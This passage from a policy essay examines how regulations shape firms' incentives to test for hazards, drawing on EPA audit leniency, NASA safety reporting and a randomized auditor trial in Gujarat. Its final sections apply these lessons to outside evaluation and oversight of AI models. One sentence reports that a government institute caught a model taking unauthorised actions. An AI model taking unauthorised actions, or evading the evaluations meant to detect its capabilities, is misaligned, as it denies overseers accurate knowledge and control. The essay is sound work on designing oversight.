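Leniency makes finding a hazard less costly for the firm. Suppose the firm in the earlier numerical example can repair a hazardous product for $20 million but must also pay a $30 million fine when it reports the hazard. Testing then lowers its expected profit by $0.2 million. If the regulator waives the fine, testing raises its expected profit by $2.2 million.

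In several well-known American cases, companies audited their own factories, discovered illegal emissions, told regulators and received large fines. Industry then demanded protection for companies that look for their own violations, as Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) recount in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*. EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy.

A fine under environmental law normally has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. According to EPA, its policy waives the first part if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days, corrects it, usually within 60 days, and meets certain other conditions. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the rest of the conditions, EPA cuts the first part by 75 percent. EPA can still take back the savings in either case.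 It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that meet the relevant conditions.

Nearly 28,000 facilities reported violations between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. Most early reports were of minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined about 3,400 violations companies had reported by 1999 and found that 91.5 percent concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17 percent of the violations EPA found through ordinary enforcement. EPA also proposed lower fines for the company-reported violations, even before any reduction. In one batch of 600 violations that EPA publicised, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

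This pattern does not prove that companies hid their emissions, because the law often requires them to monitor emissions and the policy excludes violations found through required monitoring. But the policy also excludes violations that cause serious actual harm or may present an imminent danger, so it gives companies little reason to look for their worst problems. EPA has refused relief on those grounds fewer than a dozen times, perhaps because companies with such violations seldom come forward.

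EPA's 1991 cap on penalties for unreported chemical studies led companies to disclose evidence of hazards. The companies already had those studies, so the cap encouraged disclosure rather than testing.

Companies that use the Audit Policy may also get better at policing themselves. Toffel and Short (2007) found in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that facilities that had reported violations received fewer inspections and later had better records of compliance with the Clean Air Act. The published study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found better environmental performance. In another version, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean past records and none at facilities with worse ones. Because facilities chose whether to report, some may have been improving anyway.

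Researchers disagree about whether fear of inspection leads companies to report violations. Toffel and Short cite evidence that recently inspected facilities are more likely to report. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 other violators and found no evidence that inspections increase its use.

Leniency can also excuse harm, and a company that expects forgiveness may take less care. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?* describes research in which lighter punishment for companies that report their own offences reduces crime up to a point and then increases it. The EPA limits this risk by recovering what a company saved by breaking the rules and by excluding repeat offenders. But it handles many reports through an automated system, and its inspector general has recommended better screening for criminal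 conduct and imminent hazards, according to National Law Review.

By 2001, 25 states had gone further than EPA by giving companies a legal privilege that keeps self-audit documents out of court. EPA criticised such "secrecy and amnesty" laws as much too broad. A privilege may encourage a company to look for hazards, but unlike a reduced fine, it also withholds evidence from people the hazards have injured.

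Waiving fines would have done little for the makers of Red No. 3, who stood to lose their product. Leniency helps most when the firm can correct the violation and stay in business.

American aviation protects people who report safety problems by keeping the agency that receives reports separate from the one that punishes. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report in confidence to NASA. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents.

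If the regulator learns of a violation from another source, it waives the penalty as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, incompetence or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

The FAA says NASA has never breached confidentiality. But in 2004 neither agency had a formal national programme to evaluate how well the system worked, according to government auditors cited by Toffel and Short. The system is a limited model for product safety because a pilot who reports a near miss does not put a whole aircraft type at risk of a ban. A regulator also has to know which chemical is dangerous before it can act, whereas it can fix a confusing runway without knowing who complained about it.

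### Testers the firm neither picks nor pays

Another remedy takes control of testing away from the firm. The best evidence for it comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where highly polluting factories have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

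*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator, starting in 2009. The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, each factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

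Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Repeat measurements showed that 29 percent of audit readings falsely indicated compliance. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of the factories broke the limit for particulates, but ordinary audits caught only 7 percent.

The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives and not just from more honest firms joining the trial.

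The factories also cut their emissions by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimated effect shrank to between about half and two-thirds of its original size.

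Accurate tests reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 percent of cases where inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Because the other factories cut little, the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

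The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution once they were paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped. Random assignment alone might have failed if the fee had been too low to cover the work, and auditors might have kept higher pay without doing better audits if nothing else had changed.

Each year, about 30 percent of factories under the new system submitted no audit, roughly the same share as before the trial. The law allowed the regulator to close them for this, but they usually claimed to be exempt. Auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for the visit. The trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for factories or auditors to learn how to corrupt the engineers who checked the readings.

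Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who inspects a factory.

### Liability for not testing, and relief for testing well

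Liability reforms try to make the firm bear more of the cost of ignorance. Wagner's proposal would require a manufacturer that skipped basic tests to prove that its product did not cause an illness. In the earlier example of a product that does $500 million of harm, the company ended up $75 million ahead if it did no research and $125 million behind if it did research and then withdrew the product. If the new rule raised the victims' chance of winning against an untested product from 5 to 60 percent, a company that did no research would expect to pay $300 million and end up $200 million behind, so research would become the better choice.

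If a company had to prove that its untested product was harmless, it would sometimes have to pay for illnesses it did not cause because it lacked proof. The rule would also have little effect on a company that expected to go bankrupt before the lawsuits arrived.

Lin proposed that courts treat the failure to test as a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights everyone shares, such as public health. A court could then order tests before anyone fell ill, without proof of injury. In the model, a guaranteed $5 million penalty for not testing would lead the firm to choose a test with 80 percent sensitivity over not testing. But the firm would rather run one with 20 percent sensitivity, so a court would also have to decide which tests were good enough, which judges are poorly equipped to do.

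Other proposals reward companies for testing. Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, applied the idea to nanotechnology, which uses very small engineered particles. Early studies suggested that some of these particles could pass from the lungs into the blood, but researchers had tested few of them. Like Wagner, Dana argued that fear of lawsuits may discourage manufacturers from studying the risks.

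Under Dana's plan, a company that tested its products before sale and kept monitoring them afterwards would be protected from lawsuits accusing it of failing to test or monitor. It could still be sued if it knew of a danger and responded badly. The government would oversee the tests, and the public could see the main results. Every company would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that tested. The first companies to join might receive an extra benefit, because others would be more willing to join once their competitors had.

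Relief reduces the company's loss from a finding, but badly designed relief can reward weak tests. If a firm with a clean result never had to pay for later harm, a test with 80 percent sensitivity would lower its profit by $3 million in the model, while one with 20 percent sensitivity would raise it by $3 million. The weaker test is more likely to miss a hazard, and the firm would then not have to pay for the harm. Dana's plan relies on government oversight and published results to prevent this. Regulators know less than manufacturers about new materials, but Dana argues that the offer of relief would give them the leverage to demand information.

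Wagner (2008), in *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, suggested that regulators reward a company for proving that its product is safer than a named competitor's. A manufacturer could then use its test results to win customers or get a more dangerous rival product restricted. Competitors would be more likely to find hazards, and companies would no longer share an interest in opposing tests. The approach would do little about hazards common to all competing products, and companies might exaggerate the dangers of their rivals' products.

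None of these liability proposals has evidence comparable to that from the Gujarat trial. Dana's closest precedent is an American law that shields makers of some approved medical devices from lawsuits, and he acknowledges that it is controversial.

### Fixing the hazard before banning the product

A graded response lowers the cost of a finding by letting the firm keep a product it can make safe. Under the 2003 *Listeria* rule, for example, a meat plant responds to a first positive swab by cleaning its machines instead of discarding its food. The table compares the incentives under several rules, using the figures from the original example.

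| Rule | Firm's gain from a test with 80% sensitivity ($ million) | Firm's gain from a test with 20% sensitivity ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A finding leads to a ban | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| Ban, with a $5 million penalty for not testing | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Ban, with no liability after a clean test | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| A $20 million repair replaces the ban | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| $20 million of safeguards required unless a test is clean | 16.2 | 13.8 |

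The firm prefers the better test only under the last two rules. The last rule requires every firm to install safeguards that remove the harm unless it can show that its product does not need them. A clean result saves the firm $20 million, but a mistaken clean result exposes it to $60 million in liability, so it wants an accurate test. If it could escape liability, it would prefer the weak test again.

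The model assumes that the repair works and that someone checks it. Neither is certain in practice, as the unresolved violations at the Boar's Head meat plant showed. In Gujarat, factories slightly above the pollution limit had little reason to improve because the regulator rarely punished them severely. Some hazards, such as the one posed by Red No. 3, cannot be repaired.

### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would have outsiders, rather than developers, do some of the testing of AI models. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four levels of audit for leading AI companies, from short, limited reviews to checks strong enough to support an international treaty. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to have qualified outsiders test their most capable models. Signatories may skip this if a model is sufficiently similar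 to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

Outside auditors may still lack independence if the developer chooses them. The original 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits. Developers could have chosen their certifier, as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors, and might have preferred a lenient one.

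A regulator could instead charge every large developer a fee, assign evaluators at random and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. However, few organisations can thoroughly test an advanced AI model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of its trial. The same evaluators and developers would keep meeting, so an evaluator might still want to stay on good terms with a developer.

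Repeat tests are also less reliable for AI, because the second team may miss the same capability as the first. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could similarly give evaluators a model with a hidden but harmless ability and pay them more if they find it.

Government testing, as in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further. The UK's AI Security Institute has already caught a model taking unauthorised actions. But a government tester needs skilled staff, computing power and full access to the model, and its officials may hesitate to report a dangerous capability if they think the resulting ban would be a mistake, as FDA officials did with some food dyes.

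Legal protection for outside researchers makes it more likely that someone other than the developer will find a hazard. Researchers who probe a model can break the company's terms of use and risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2025 a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research, accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and share those reports with other developers whose models may have the same flaws.

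Such protection could make a developer more willing to test a public model, but it would not encourage testing of a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Employees can report on unreleased models. California's Senate Bill 53 protects staff responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the country. These protections make concealment riskier, but employees cannot report results from tests that were never run. The protections would do more to encourage testing if they also clearly covered employees who report that managers cancelled a test.

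Minimum standards for elicitation would limit how weak a test a developer could choose, as required detection limits do for makers of animal drugs. The European code asks developers to use the best available methods for bringing out a model's capabilities and to match the effort that people trying to misuse it could realistically make. A more precise rule might require at least 150 independent tries at each dangerous task. If the model failed every try, the developer could rule out a success rate above about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

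A rule requiring a fixed number of tests, such as 150, would be easy to check, but a developer could meet it by repeating one ineffective method. A general duty to use the best methods would prohibit this but would be harder to enforce. Either standard would need frequent revision, and a developer might stop at the minimum even when it knew of a better test.

Lawmakers can also impose duties that apply regardless of test results, such as requiring every developer above a certain size to protect its models from theft, report serious incidents and publish its test methods. A developer could not avoid these duties by not testing, and a bad result would add less to its costs. Developers would have a reason to test if they could remove some safeguards by showing that a model did not need them. Anthropic had this reason after it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

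Universal duties would make developers waste money protecting harmless models. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, so most proposals cover only large developers or models that took a lot of computing power to train. A small developer with an unusually dangerous model could therefore escape the duties.

### The case for keeping an absolute ban

Supporters of an absolute ban can answer that softer rules give companies too much to bargain over. A company can argue that a partial repair is good enough, ask for more time or lobby for a higher threshold. AI developers have already revised some of their own thresholds. Outsiders can also enforce a strict ban when the regulator is reluctant to, as Public Citizen did with two cosmetic dyes and other consumer groups did with Red No. 3.

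Under the Delaney Clause, companies and officials cannot negotiate over the ban itself, so they argue about the evidence and the timing, as they did with Red No. 3 and carbadox. A strict ban like this is harder to weaken once a substance is found to cause cancer, but it also gives companies more reason to prevent that finding.

A ban can also stop firms from developing dangerous products. Suppose a product costs $60 million to develop and has a 50 percent chance of being hazardous, with the other figures as in the original example. If the firm must run the test with 80 percent sensitivity and any finding leads to a ban, it expects to lose $7 million and will probably not start. If the rule instead allows the firm to repair the product for $20 million, it expects to gain $25 million and goes ahead. A product with only a 10 percent chance of being hazardous remains profitable under either rule.

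This is a strong argument when no repair is reliable, because the ban leads companies to choose safer designs before they have spent much money. If the repair does work, however, the ban also prevents useful products that could have been made safe. The ban deters the company only if testing is compulsory, because otherwise the company would expect to gain $10 million by selling the risky product untested.

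Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to combine it with compulsory outside testing. A company cannot skip a test that someone else runs, and it has less influence over the result if it neither picks nor pays the tester. The evidence from Gujarat is somewhat encouraging, because auditors there became more honest even though a bad report could lead to a factory's closure.

But a ban also makes it more valuable to corrupt or mislead the tester. In the original example, a firm whose product has tested positive loses $100 million if the tester reports the result honestly, and expects to pay $60 million in liability if the tester hides it. The firm would therefore pay up to $40 million for a false report. If an honest report led to a $20 million repair instead, the firm would pay nothing for a false one. Gujarat's factories could likewise cut their pollution and stay open, which a permanent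 ban would not allow.

Regulators may also struggle to set a strict standard for compulsory tests. Dana warned that if a new technology must meet a very demanding standard before sale, testing can become so long and expensive that it acts as a moratorium. If regulators instead approve products despite weak evidence, they and the companies may trust the approval and neglect monitoring afterwards. Supporters of a ban may welcome a moratorium on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, since repairs might come too late.

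Outside testers also have to know that a product exists, and an AI developer can keep a model secret. A government could require developers to report every large training run. Inspectors would then know where to look without relying on capability test results. They would still depend on the developer's staff for much of their information about a model, and those staff would have the strongest reasons to say little under an absolute ban.
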